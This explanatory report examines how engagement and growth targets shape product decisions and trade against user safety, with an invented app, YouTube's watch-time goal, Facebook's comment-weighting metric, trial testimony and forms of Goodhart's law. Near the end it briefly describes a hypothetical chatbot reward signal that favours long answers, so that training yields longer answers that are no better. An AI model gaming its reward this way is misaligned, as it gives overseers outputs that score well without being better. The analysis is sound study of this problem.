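# Metric optimisation as a source of harm: how growth targets trade off against safety in product decisions

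## What is a growth target, and what does it leave out?

A growth target is a number that a company commits to raise by a set date, such as daily users, time spent or revenue. Most large consumer technology companies use such targets to guide product decisions, and much of the time this is unobjectionable. It becomes a problem when a change that would protect users would also lower the number. Social media companies, and more recently the makers of AI chatbots, face lawsuits and government inquiries over whether they put growth ahead of users' safety. The companies generally deny doing so.

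The terms used in this argument are easiest to learn from an example. Tern is an invented app, a free short-video service with advertising. Its management has committed to growing from 10 million to 12 million daily active users by the end of December.

### The vocabulary

Daily active users are the distinct people who use a product on a given day. Snap, which makes the messaging app Snapchat, counts any registered, logged-in user who visits at least once in a 24-hour period, and averages the daily counts over a quarter (Snap, 2026). Under this definition, someone who opens the app for four seconds to clear a notification counts the same as someone who spends the evening using it.

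Maya, a Tern user, watches for ten minutes on the bus and another fifty in bed. She counts as one daily active user, with two sessions (continuous visits) and sixty minutes of time spent. If she returns next week, she also adds to retention, the share of users who come back after a given period. For example, if 1,000 people install Tern on 1 March and 400 of them open it on 8 March, seven-day retention is 40%. Engagement is the umbrella term for all these kinds of measured use, as well as clicks, likes and comments. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) defines it as behaviour that arises in normal use and that people think correlates with value to the user, the platform or someone else. Under this definition, the correlation may be only a belief, and the value may go to someone other than the user.

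Which video Maya sees next depends on the ranking objective, the formula that a recommendation system maximises when it chooses what to show. According to Stray and colleagues it is typically a weighted mix of predicted reactions, together with other signals such as the credibility of the source. Tern's might be

score = P(finishes the video) + 5 × P(comments on it)

where P is the predicted probability for this particular user. A clip about mending a tap, which Maya has a 60% chance of finishing and a 2% chance of commenting on, scores 0.70. A clip that insults her football club, with a 45% chance of a finish and a 10% chance of a comment, scores 0.95 and goes first. The 5 is a choice that somebody at Tern made, perhaps because people who comment tend to come back.

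To change the formula, Tern's engineers run an A/B test. They give the new version to a random 1% of users and compare them with users of the current one. A launch review, the meeting or process in which the company decides whether a tested change goes to everybody, then considers the results. It usually looks at more than the main target. A guardrail metric is a number that a change must not worsen beyond a set limit, whatever the change does for the target. Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, give the exact rule at the music service Spotify: the team fixes a margin in advance, and the test must provide evidence that the true effect on the guardrail, δ, satisfies δ > −margin. A small loss can therefore pass. In their worked example a team wants more minutes of music and uses podcast minutes as the guardrail, so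 that music does not grow at the expense of podcasts. The word suggests safety, but what this guardrail protects is another kind of listening. (The same example does include a separate check on the share of users whose app crashes.)

Suppose Tern adds a chatbot. Its developers train the underlying AI model partly on users' thumbs-up ratings. The reward signal is the score that this training teaches the model to raise. Unlike a ranking objective, which is used to choose among existing videos, a reward signal shapes what the model writes. The term is sometimes used more loosely. *AgentX* (2026), which describes AI agents that propose, code and test ranking changes at the Chinese video app Kuaishou, applies "reward signal" to the A/B results.

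### Why companies steer by these numbers

Companies use growth targets mostly because they can be measured quickly. Tern's owners want a business that still earns money in five years, but a test can't run that long. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities, who all agreed that platforms care about outcomes too slow for a typical experiment to capture. Platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run 10,000 to 100,000 or more experiments a year, and a typical one lasts between three days and three months. Platforms therefore rely on proxy metrics, which are measurable quantities that stand in for something harder to measure. The workshop's standard problem was to predict how a ranking change will affect daily active users in six months, given seven days of clicks, likes,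 comments and return visits. A similar problem may exist for chatbots, where the change is to the model or its standing instructions.

Measuring profit directly does not avoid this problem. *The Noise Is the Signal* (2026) analyses 262 experiments from one platform, whose main metric was profit during the test and the four weeks after it. This profit metric was the least reliably measured of 70.

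A shared number also lets people who never meet work towards the same goal. Tern's notifications and search teams can run their own tests every week and still agree on what counts as a success. Schultzberg and colleagues point out that without an agreed rule, teams can apply different standards.

Growth targets are also linked to revenue. Tern sells advertising, and it shows more advertisements when more people watch for longer. Snap reports average revenue per user, which it defines as quarterly revenue divided by average daily active users. For the first quarter of 2026 this was about $3.17, based on revenue of $1,529 million and 483 million users. Meta (2026), the owner of Facebook and Instagram, reported 3.60 billion daily users for June 2026 in the same set of investor highlights as its quarterly revenue of $60.8 billion. For a subscription service, retention matters more than minutes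 watched, since subscribers pay the same however much they watch. Usage and revenue are less closely linked than a per-user average makes them appear, though. Stray and colleagues note that in many settings better-optimised recommendations do not translate directly into revenue.

Teams have good reasons to track these numbers. If an update breaks Tern's play button, sessions fall within the hour and somebody fixes it. If hardly anyone returns after the first week, the product is probably no good. The short-run numbers also predict the longer-run ones fairly well. In 95% of the 200 Netflix tests that Sigerson and colleagues cite, the launch decision at two weeks would have matched the decision at two months. But the later numbers are also the platform's own metrics, so the match doesn't show whether users are better off.

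### What sixty minutes can mean

Tern's log has the same entry for Maya's hour whatever kept her there. She may have stayed because she was learning to mend a tap, or because she was miserable and unable to sleep. She may also have meant to stop after ten minutes, but each new clip started before she had decided whether to watch it.

Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) point out in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* that a person may reply to a post out of anger, or watch addictive videos out of temptation. Some actions are better evidence of what people value than others, they add, and an explicit like is stronger evidence than a click. Use can even go up because a product got worse. Sigerson and colleagues recount that when engineers at Microsoft's search engine Bing deliberately degraded its results, users put more effort into refining their queries and only gradually came back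 less often. The same measure can also mean different things for different people. Stray and colleagues note that if older users read more slowly, time on a page will overstate how much they liked it.

In *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, Lerman (2026) argues that researchers should distinguish behaviour from preference and value, since what people do in the moment may not be what they would want on reflection. Quick emotional reactions are frequent and easy to predict, so a system that learns from behaviour will learn mostly from them. Lerman calls the resulting mismatch "functional, not intended", meaning that the software does what its designers built it to do. The argument is theoretical, and Lerman grants that the causal effect of social media on mental health remains in dispute, but the distinction between behaviour and preference does not depend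 on how that dispute is resolved.

Tern could ask people directly. Facebook has asked users whether individual posts were worth their time, and YouTube runs satisfaction surveys. But surveys normally reach a very small fraction of users, and a company can show them only so many, so most day-to-day product decisions still rely on behavioural data. Some of these behavioural metrics are proxies for other proxies. *PROXIMA* (2026) simulates A/B tests with data from a short-video platform and checks how well early watch time, session starts and click-through predict long-term total watch time and retention, but none of these metrics measures whether users benefited from watching.

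Even the head count is softer than it looks. Meta has to work out which accounts belong to the same person, and Meta's *Form 10-Q* (2026), a quarterly filing to the US securities regulator, puts the likely error at about 3% of its daily total. On 3.60 billion people that is more than 100 million, roughly as many as Meta reported gaining over the year. (If the error runs the same way every year, the growth figure is more trustworthy than the total.)

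### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, which comes from monetary policy, is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once it becomes a target. In the early 1970s, central banks that wanted to control inflation began to set targets for the money supply. Each picked the measure of money that had kept the steadiest relationship with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the measures the banks had chosen. Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, had watched this happen in Britain under a system of monetary management introduced in 1971. He described the experience as troublesome in a paper for a 1975 conference in Sydney, later republished as a chapter in *Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart, 1984).

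Goodhart remarked at the conference that a pattern in past data tends to "collapse" when someone uses it "for control purposes". He meant it more or less as a joke, and in the account reprinted in *Goodhart's law* (2018) he calls it a throwaway line based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the familiar version about measures and targets in 1997.

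Suppose analysts at Tern notice that people who are active on day 7 tend to be active on day 60, and management makes day-7 activity the target. A team then discovers that sending a notification every seventh day raises day-7 activity. Day-60 activity doesn't change, because the extra visitors came to clear the notification. A participant in the workshop that Sigerson and colleagues describe gave much the same example and called it "metric gaming". Judging by the Netflix figures, this is only a tendency, and several causal mechanisms can produce it.

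A measure can fail in the way Goodhart's law describes without hurting anyone. Tern's notifications, for example, waste only a little of people's time. Harm can also occur when the measure is accurate, since a company can count its revenue correctly and still earn it by doing damage.

### Three complaints with different remedies

Critics of growth targets often fail to separate complaints that call for different remedies. One complaint is that the target itself is harmful. Suppose Tern commits to increasing the minutes that 13-year-olds watch after midnight. Even the most scrupulous team would do harm by meeting this target, so the only remedy is to drop it.

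A sound target can also lead a team to use a harmful method. Wanting more people to come back next month is reasonable, and Tern could achieve it with better videos. If a team instead sends messages that falsely hint that a friend has mentioned the user, the problem is the messages, and Tern can ban false notifications while keeping the target.

A company can also accept a known harm to meet a growth target. Tern tests a safety setting (a default, limit, filter or rule meant to reduce harm) that stops adult strangers from messaging teenagers. Reports of unwanted contact halve, and daily active users among teenagers fall by 1%. The launch reviewers see both figures and keep the old default. Nobody has tricked users, and the target may be an ordinary one. The complaint is about what the reviewers knew and how they weighed it, so the remedy has to change how such decisions are made.

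Accepting a known harm is not always wrong. Any product that lets people talk to one another carries some risk, and a company that accepted none would have to close. A critic still has to show how large the harm was, who bore it, and what the company would have had to give up to avoid it. Companies also sometimes put other goals ahead of a growth metric. Meta tells investors, in a list of business risks, that it has changed its ranking to improve the user experience in ways that reduced time spent, but it gives no dates or amounts.

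### How much weight the evidence bears

Outsiders rarely see a launch review. They rely instead on court records, leaked or disclosed documents and journalism, which are not all equally strong evidence.

A court's finding is the strongest, because both sides have had the chance to present evidence and challenge the other's. But it settles only the claims before that court, to that court's standard of proof (in most US civil cases, more likely than not), and a higher court may reverse it. Much of what judges sign is not a finding. A US judge who declines to dismiss a lawsuit at the outset has only assumed that the plaintiff's factual claims are true. A consent judgment is a settlement that a court enters as an enforceable order, usually without the company admitting wrongdoing.

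Witnesses under oath risk prosecution if they lie, and at trial the other side can cross-examine them. But they forget things, and both serving executives and dismissed employees have something at stake. People write internal documents at the time, usually without a courtroom in mind. These documents are good evidence that somebody knew or proposed something, but much weaker evidence that the company decided it, because a slide may hold one researcher's opinion, and whoever releases slides chooses which ones. Still, the slide on the screen that day is better evidence of what people at Tern's launch review knew than a vice-president's recollection six years later, even under oath.

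The reliability of a press report depends on its sources. A report that reproduces a document is nearly as reliable as the document itself, but when a report relies on unnamed people, readers have to trust the reporter. An allegation is a claim that a party says it will prove. A complaint may quote genuine documents, and those quotations deserve more weight than the allegations around them.

Meta's spring 2026 filing contains several of these grades within a few pages. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, alleges that Meta failed to comply with a privacy order and violated children's privacy law. Meta is contesting these allegations before the agency and in federal court. The order came out of a 2019 settlement, so it is enforceable but does not establish what Meta did. In April 2025 the European Commission decided that Meta's offer of a paid subscription without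 advertisements did not comply with the EU's Digital Markets Act. Meta has appealed this regulator's finding.

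## How does a growth target become a product decision?

Tern, the invented video app, has promised 2 million more daily active users by the end of December. No engineer can work on that number directly, so the managers divide it up. They ask the sign-up team for 700,000 of the new users, the notifications team for 500,000 and the recommendations team for 800,000. The recommendations team then runs A/B tests to find changes that bring people back. A good change raises daily active users by 0.4%, or 40,000 people, so the team needs about twenty of them in the year, or one every two and a half weeks.

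In June somebody on the team proposes to stop recommending extreme-diet videos to teenagers, and the test shows a loss of 0.4%. Approving the change would cancel one of the year's twenty wins, so the yearly goal now counts against a particular safety setting, even though nobody has ordered the launch reviewers to put growth ahead of teenagers' health. The team's manager, who gets a bonus in January only if the team delivers its 800,000, would have to find another win to replace it. If the reviewers approve the change anyway, engineers add it to the ranking objective as a new weight or penalty, and it starts to affect what people see.

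YouTube has publicly described the upper part of such a chain. The fullest evidence for the lower part comes from internal Facebook documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, disclosed to the US securities regulator and Congress in 2021. Evidence about pay is more limited, and most of it is testimony.

### YouTube's billion hours

YouTube used to recommend videos according to how many clicks they received, which rewarded misleading titles and thumbnails. *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* (2012) announced a move towards time watched. In an account YouTube published in 2021, Cristos Goodrow, a vice-president of engineering, gave the example of someone looking for Wimbledon highlights who opens one promising video after another and finds only fans talking about the match. Each click counts as a success, even though the viewer hasn't found the highlights. According to Goodrow,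 views fell by 20% as soon as YouTube added watch time to the system. The company accepted the loss because it no longer trusted view counts as a measure of success.

Watch time was therefore a better proxy metric than the one it replaced, and it also suited a company that wanted to grow. In another 2012 post, YouTube observed that people watched over 4 billion hours of its videos a month but several hours of television a day, so it had "a lot of growing to do". Its recommendations now favoured videos that lengthened the whole visit, including time spent on later videos. In the post, YouTube treated extra viewing as a sign that people were happier with what they had found, but Maya's hour in bed makes that inference doubtful.

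That autumn Salar Kamangar, then chief executive, and his deputies set a target of a billion hours of viewing a day by the end of 2016. Efrati's *YouTube Revenue Lags Forecasts as Competition Mounts* reports that this meant a tenfold increase, to about a fifth of the time people spent watching television. Intent HQ's *Best Practices Checklist*, a guide to corporate goal-setting, describes how YouTube turned the four-year goal into yearly objectives and quarterly results, with watch time as the one core metric. Susan Wojcicki took over as chief executive in 2014, when the company was a third of the way there. MediaPost quotes her as saying that a clear and measurable objective would energise people. In *You know what's cool?*, Goodrow announced that viewers had reached the billion in 2016 and said the total represented their enjoyment.

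Bergen and Shaw (2019), in *YouTube Now Tracks 'Quality Watch Time'*, reported that YouTube used its corporate metrics as targets for most business and technical decisions, including staff pay and the design of the recommendation system. Critics inside and outside the company told Bergen and Shaw that watch time had rewarded outlandish and offensive videos. A spokeswoman said that YouTube had adopted watch time to reduce clickbait and that it used many metrics to measure success.

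YouTube has since added other signals. The spokeswoman dated the turn towards "satisfaction" to 2016. The company asks viewers in surveys to rate a video from one to five stars, and counts only the time spent on videos rated four or five stars as "valued watchtime". Few people answer, so engineers trained a model on the existing answers to predict everyone else's, and they check its predictions against answers withheld from training. Bergen and Shaw found that by 2019 YouTube also had an internal metric called "quality watch time", although it had not settled how to define quality. YouTube never dropped watch time. Search Engine Journal reports a 2025 account from the company in which surveys supplement clicks and watch time.

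Satisfaction is also an imperfect measure. Goodrow's 2021 account acknowledges that someone may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat. YouTube therefore uses human raters to identify "borderline" material, and since 2019 it has demoted this material whatever its score. YouTube says that US watch time of such videos from recommendations outside viewers' subscriptions fell by 70%. An earlier demotion of tabloid-style videos raised total watch time by 0.5% over two and a half months. These are the company's own figures, but if they are right, the tabloid demotion was a safety measure that did not reduce growth.

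In February 2026 Goodrow defended the billion-hour goal in a Los Angeles court, where a 20-year-old woman was suing YouTube and Meta over harm to her mental health. Her lawyer, Mark Lanier, showed the jury company documents that listed engagement as a performance priority, and argued that Goodrow had profited personally because his pay rose with the share price. Channels TV's *YouTube Exec Says Goal Was Viewer Value Not Addiction* (2026) quotes Goodrow's answer: "YouTube is not designed to maximize time." He said the aim was to give people value, and pointed to viewing timers and prompts to take a break. That may well describe YouTube today, but it is harder to reconcile with 2012 to 2016, when the company's central goal was an amount of viewing time. Huamani's *YouTube appeals verdict, argues it isn't a social media platform* (2026) reports that YouTube appealed the jury's verdict.

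### Facebook puts a price on a comment

In 2017, comments, likes and reshares on Facebook were falling, and people had been writing fewer posts of their own for years. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal investigation based on the disclosed documents, reports that employees feared users might eventually leave altogether. In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, announced that he was changing product managers' goal from helping people find relevant content to helping them interact with friends and family. He cited research that passive viewing was worse for well-being, and said he expected time spent on Facebook to fall. In an internal training video, an employee linked the ethical reason to the commercial one, saying that people would probably leave the app if it was bad for them.

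The company called its new metric "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. A team had little more than a month to decide how much each kind of interaction should count. Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, a CNN report on the same disclosures, describes how they did it. They surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which feedback they found meaningful. They also analysed experiments in which some posts got a few extra likes or comments, and used the results to predict how many more posts people would then write. The weights therefore partly reflected what users said they valued and partly what would get them to post again. The team settled on these points for the first half of 2018:

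| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Hagey and Horwitz give different figures for event replies, but the two reports otherwise agree. Facebook counted a comment as significant if it had at least five different tokens (roughly, words). It then multiplied the points by a factor for closeness, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

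These points measured whether the company was meeting its goal, and Facebook organised the News Feed to produce as many of them as possible. Adam Mosseri, who ran the feed at the time, outlined the method publicly. Mosseri (2018), in *News Feed Ranking in Three Minutes Flat*, explained that the software predicts how likely a user is to comment on a story, share it and so on, and then gives each story a relevancy score. In simplified form the score is a weighted sum like Tern's,

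score = Σ wₐ × P(a)

where wₐ is the weight of action a and P(a) its predicted probability. The real system had many more terms, some of them negative.

Suppose a user has a 10% chance of liking Post A, a friend's holiday photo, and a 0.5% chance of writing a long comment on it. The same user has a 4% chance of liking Post B, which is about a political row, and a 2% chance of writing a long comment on it.

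Post A: 1 × 0.10 + 30 × 0.005 = 0.25

Post B: 1 × 0.04 + 30 × 0.02 = 0.64

Post B ranks first, although the user is less than half as likely to like it. The posts tie at 0.12 when the comment weight is 4, and Post B leads at any higher weight, so at 30 it is well ahead. The closeness factor could put Post A first, because Post B's score falls to about 0.19 if the people arguing under it are strangers. But the score doesn't depend on what a comment says, so a five-word insult adds as much as a five-word congratulation.

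A Facebook spokeswoman told CNN that the new metric was not a "sea change", because the company had already used likes, comments and shares in ranking. She also said the metric was based on significant research, and that Facebook had run three tests on some of its users before launch.

### What the new metric rewarded

The change succeeded on most of the numbers Facebook cared about. Tests in August 2018 showed that it had slowed the fall in comments and mostly improved the count of daily users. An internal research note from November 2019 credited it with gains in daily use and revenue across 2018. The documents seem to conflict over time spent. Hagey and Horwitz report that it fell, but according to Metz, the 2019 note lists time spent looking at the News Feed among the gains.

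Facebook adjusted quickly where its meaningful social interactions (MSI) metric hurt growth. In April 2018, analysts found that the metric was reducing daily use on Android phones in India. By the end of September, the company had identified 11 countries in which it used a mix of MSI and recommended video instead of MSI alone.

But when data scientists surveyed users in the summer of 2018, many said their feeds had got worse. That autumn Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, emailed a Facebook official to complain that the most divisive material was spreading furthest. His example was a BuzzFeed list of things that white people are guilty of saying, which drew 16,000 comments, many of them attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. Peretti had a commercial interest, since BuzzFeed's traffic had dropped by 13% in the first half of the year. However, a Facebook researcher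 checked in November and found that posts linking to BuzzFeed got more clicks when their comments were more negative. The same was true across 13 other popular publishers and sites.

Facebook staff also heard from political parties. In an internal report of April 2019, two researchers relayed an estimate from one Polish party's social media team that its posts had gone from 50% to 80% negative because of the new ranking. Parties in Spain said that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. Parties have good reason to blame an algorithm for their own negative posts, but these accounts fit the company's data. Researchers found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts, which the formula favoured. According to Nieman Lab (2021), another 2019 report found that the change had pushed up articles on divisive topics such as abortion, religion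 and guns.

None of this shows how much angrier Facebook's users became, or how much of that anger would have existed anyway. Andy Stone, a Facebook spokesman, told the Journal that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the platform existed. Lars Backstrom, the vice-president of engineering responsible for ranking, said that people will exploit any optimisation, and that the company had an integrity team to find and reduce such problems.

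### The proposed fixes

Much of that team's work concerned reshares. In April 2019 one data scientist proposed limiting "deep reshares", posts that reach people who neither follow nor know the original author. The team later looked at a term in the formula called "downstream MSI", which raised a post's score if the software predicted that people further along the chain of reshares would comment on it or share it. In early tests, reducing this term for civic and health information cut the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020.

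Anna Stepanov, who led the team working on these issues, then asked Zuckerberg to extend it to other subjects. She wrote in an internal memo that April that he was open to testing the idea but did not think the company could "go broad", and that "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." The memo is a subordinate's second-hand summary of a meeting, but she wrote it at the time for colleagues who had to act on it. It also shows a guardrail metric being used in an unexpected way, to protect engagement during the test of a safety measure. Hagey and Horwitz report no figure for what would have counted as material.

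In August 2021 Facebook announced wider tests of a similar idea for political content, giving less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share it. Backstrom said the company had concluded that, for sensitive subjects, the drawbacks of engagement-based signals outweighed the benefits.

The dispute over the "angry" reaction lasted longer, and its outcome is better documented. Merrill and Oremus (2021) reconstructed it from the same disclosures in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, written for the Washington Post. From 2017 Facebook valued each reaction emoji at five likes, on the theory that choosing one took more effort than tapping "like" and so showed a stronger response. One employee warned early on that favouring controversial posts might let in more spam, abuse and clickbait. In 2018 the company cut the value of every reaction to four likes. By 2019 its data scientists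 had found that angry reactions were "much more frequent" on political misinformation, toxic posts and anti-vaccine material.

From July 2019 employees circulated proposals to count some reactions the same as a like, or not at all. Somebody stopped a worldwide launch at the last minute. A staff member later wrote that "the voice of caution" had won by declining to treat different emotions differently. In support of that position, colleagues had pointed out that anger is a core human emotion, and that posts which provoke it may be essential to protests against corrupt governments. In 2020, after further research showed that people disliked receiving angry reactions on their own posts, Facebook cut every reaction to 1.5 points. That September it stopped counting single-character comments, set "angry" to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to 2. Public relations played some part in the choice of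 weights. Metz quotes a July 2020 document in which staff asked the communications department whether 0 or 0.5 would be more "externally defendable".

After the change, users saw less misinformation and less graphic violence, and company data scientists found no effect on how active they were. Merrill and Oremus conclude that there had been no trade-off, which seems right for this one weight. But angry reactions were rare: a 2020 document counted 429 million a week, against 63 billion likes. Even at five points each, they would have added up to about 2.1 billion points, roughly 3% of what likes contributed, so it isn't surprising that removing them had little effect on activity. Reshares and comments mattered much more to the formula, so the result for one emoji doesn't show that a broad cut to downstream MSI would also have had little effect.

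High weights could also defeat Facebook's existing safety measures. The software might demote a suspect post by halving its score. The average post scored a few hundred, but in 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit, and a few posts scored as much as a billion. Halving a score that high would still leave the post at the top of the feed. Live video, which the company was promoting, could carry a weight of 600, and an internal document linked this to the very rapid spread of several low-quality videos. Facebook capped the weight at 60 after the riot at the US Capitol in January 2021, and did not answer the Post's questions about it.

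Facebook rejected the general charge. Monika Bickert, its head of global policy management, told the Associated Press, in a report carried by Fortune, "We do not and we have not prioritized engagement over safety." Facebook also said that people could not draw fair conclusions from a curated selection of millions of documents, and that it had spent $13 billion on safety. The objection about selection is partly fair, since Haugen chose what to copy. It is weaker for the April 2020 memo, because Facebook could have released other records of the same decision.

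### Reviews and pay

An engineer may also have personal reasons to care about a metric. Haugen told a Senate subcommittee in October 2021 that Zuckerberg had chosen not to remove downstream MSI. Asked why, she said that bonuses were still tied to the metric, Good Morning America reports. The Nation Thailand's *Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen tells lawmakers that meaningful reform is necessary* reports her reasoning that people stay or leave according to what they earn, and that many would lose their bonuses if a change lowered MSI. It also reports that Zuckerberg had given Congress a contrary account of how the company rewards its employees.

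Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, gave similar evidence under oath in August 2026, at a federal trial in Oakland, California, in which four states accused the company of designing its apps to hook young people. *Instagram took 'don't ask, don't tell' approach to kids, former engineer testifies* (Ortutay, 2026) reports his testimony that performance reviews and pay for staff on user-facing products focused mostly on user numbers and how long people spent with the products. "In that context, safety was an afterthought," he said. Insurance Journal's *Zuckerberg Did Not Make Child Safety a Priority at Meta* (2026) adds that he named MSI and daily active users among the metrics used to reward employees. Meta denied the states' allegations and argued that Béjar's opinions went beyond the scope of his work.

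Béjar never worked at Facebook as an employee under MSI, which affects how much weight his account can bear. He was an employee from 2009 to 2015, Facebook introduced MSI in 2018, and he returned as an outside contractor from 2019 to 2021. According to Claims Journal's *Zuckerberg Encouraged Growth Over Child Safety, Ex-Meta Executive Testifies at Trial* (2026), he acknowledged under cross-examination that he had lacked access to some resources as a contractor, and that Meta employed hundreds of people on safety, some of whom he considered well qualified. However, Haugen had described the link between MSI and bonuses five years earlier, while the metric was in use.

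Zuckerberg testified in the Los Angeles case in February 2026 that he does not instruct his teams to focus on how much time people spend on an app. California Insider reports that his "north star" was a product that gives users value. He and Béjar could both be telling the truth, since a chief executive doesn't have to tell a team to focus on time spent if its performance reviews already depend on it. Meta's review criteria and bonus formulas for those years would be better evidence on this point than the testimony of any of the three witnesses.

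Béjar also testified that Meta had "no goals, no metrics" for checking the ages of users it suspected of being under 13. Meta says it works to find and ban such accounts. If Béjar is right, an employee who did these checks well would have had no number to show for it at the end of the year.

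## Why does harm escape the measurements that growth is judged by?

Economists had modelled jobs like age-checking at Meta long before Béjar testified about it. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) consider an employer who wants several things from a worker but can measure only some of them. They begin with a dispute over paying teachers by test results. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which the tests did not cover. A bonus may make people work harder, but it also directs their attention to the work that earns it.

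Pay partly explains why companies miss harm, but even a company with flat salaries would have trouble seeing some kinds of it because of how users behave and how A/B tests work.

### Paying for the measurable part of a job

In the model, a worker splits time between a task that the employer can measure, perhaps with some error, and one that it cannot measure at all. Pay is a fixed wage plus a bonus proportional to the measured result. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that an hour on either task takes the same effort, and that the worker will work some hours without a bonus and doesn't mind how to divide them between the tasks. They also assume that the employer gets nothing of value unless the worker does some of the unmeasured task.

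Suppose a Tern engineer is content to work 40 hours a week on a flat salary, running growth experiments and looking for ways that strangers could use new features to reach children. Let the value of the week to Tern be √(growth hours × safety hours). The engineer splits the week as the manager asks, and 20 hours on each gives a value of 20. Now Tern adds a bonus for growth. However small the bonus is, the engineer earns more for an hour of growth work than for an hour of safety work, so the engineer spends the whole week on growth and the value falls to zero. Tern does best with no bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove this for any job that meets their assumptions, even if the worker is indifferent to financial risk.

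Few real engineers would abandon safety for a token bonus. The model's result is so extreme because its worker has no preference between the tasks, whereas many people care whether children are safe. In a more general version of the model, the best bonus is smaller if the two tasks compete for the worker's effort and larger if doing one makes the other easier.

The assumption that the unmeasured task is vital to the employer matters more here, because the theorem concerns what is best for the employer and the worker together. If unsafe features injure children without ever costing Tern money, a growth bonus may suit Tern's owners very well. Self-interest would then be enough to explain why Tern neglects safety, whereas the model can explain why a company neglects something it needs itself.

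Holmstrom and Milgrom also conclude that an employer should put easily measured tasks into one job and the rest into another, with strong bonuses only for the first. Facebook's separate integrity team roughly fits this advice. But a launch review can't divide the work this way, because a ranking change is a single decision that affects both growth and safety.

### The dispute over goal-setting

Psychologists have argued about whether targets affect real people like this. Edwin Locke and Gary Latham spent decades gathering evidence that people achieve more with specific, difficult goals than when told to do their best. In *Goals Gone Wild*, Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues (2009) accepted that such goals can raise performance but argued that researchers had largely ignored the damage. In one experiment they describe, students proofread a paragraph that contained both grammatical mistakes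 and blatant errors of content. Those told to do their best were more likely to correct both kinds than those given a goal for one kind. In another, people selecting stocks sacrificed quality when they had hard targets for both quantity and quality. In a third, people misreported their own results more often when they had a specific, challenging goal, especially if they had only just missed it.

The article also cites the retailer Sears, which gave its car-repair staff a sales quota of $147 an hour in the early 1990s. Staff across the company overcharged customers and did unnecessary repairs. The chairman, Edward Brennan, acknowledged that the goal-setting process had created an environment in which "mistakes did occur".

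Locke and Latham replied in *Has Goal Setting Gone Wild, or Have Its Attackers Abandoned Good Scholarship?* According to CBS News' *When Academics Go Wild*, they accused their critics of relying too heavily on anecdotes and told them to stop acting as "reporters with an axe to grind". They accepted the cheating result but asked whether it was typical, and said they had been among the first to warn managers about the dangers of goals. In a rejoinder, *On Good Scholarship, Goal Setting, and Scholars Gone Wild* (2009), Ordóñez and colleagues agreed that the result was not typical, but suspected that it would be if more studies gave people the chance to cheat. They argued that the usual laboratory task is designed so that people cannot neglect an unmeasured outcome. In the same journal issue, Latham and Locke's *Science and Ethics* (2009) returned to the question of what should count as evidence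 against goal-setting.

Locke and Latham are right that scandals are weak evidence of how often goals do damage, since companies with quotas and no scandal don't make the news. But the rejoinder's point about laboratory tasks is strong, because an experiment that records only performance on the goal can't detect neglect of anything else, however many times researchers repeat it. In their own summary of the evidence, Locke and Latham also limit the benefit of difficult goals to people without conflicting ones. Tern's recommendations team has to add 800,000 users and avoid hurting teenagers, and these goals conflict whenever a change that would add users would also hurt teenagers.

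### Four forms of Goodhart's law

A metric can mislead a company even if nobody's pay depends on it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as a case in which optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. The paper distinguishes four forms, which often occur together.

In regressional Goodhart, the proxy equals the goal plus random error. Tern tests 200 ranking changes and launches the few that raise watch time most. If the goal is value to users, some of these changes scored well because people valued them and some scored well by chance. Suppose the errors vary as much as the true effects, and both follow bell curves centred on zero. Then a change that measures +2% has a true effect of about +1%. Tern has overestimated its progress, but its users are still better off than if it had chosen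 changes at random.

Optimising a proxy can do harm if very large errors are common. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, start from the same equation, assume that the error is independent of the goal, and examine what happens as selection becomes stricter. With bell-curve errors, the correlation between proxy and goal among the top scorers fades extremely slowly. If the errors have a heavier tail than the goal, meaning that huge outliers are more common, the correlation can turn negative, and pushing the proxy further does harm. They call this the strong form of the law, and distinguish it from the weak form, in which further optimisation is useless but not harmful.

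Their rule of thumb for heavy-tailed errors is that a proxy whose correlation with the goal is 0.9 is unsafe for selecting anything narrower than the top 49%. Tern would need a correlation of 0.99995 to pick the top 1% safely. The theorem doesn't establish whether the errors in watch time have heavy tails. It also relies on the strong assumption of independence, which Majka and El-Mhamdi drop in *The Strong, weak and benign Goodhart's law*.

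Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes people into a range where the old relationship between the metric and the goal no longer holds. Tern's surveys may show that people who watch for 40 minutes a day are happier with the app than people who watch for 10. That doesn't mean four hours is better still, and few of the people surveyed watched that much. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of AI agents, notes that extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart, because a system's behaviour changes sharply as it scales up.

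Causal Goodhart results from acting on a correlation without understanding what produces it. Tern's seventh-day notifications failed for this reason. People who come back unprompted on day 7 already like the app, and a notification doesn't make anyone like it more. The same could happen to a chatbot. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the hypothetical case of a reward signal that favours long answers because informative answers tend to be long. Training on it then produces longer answers that are no better.

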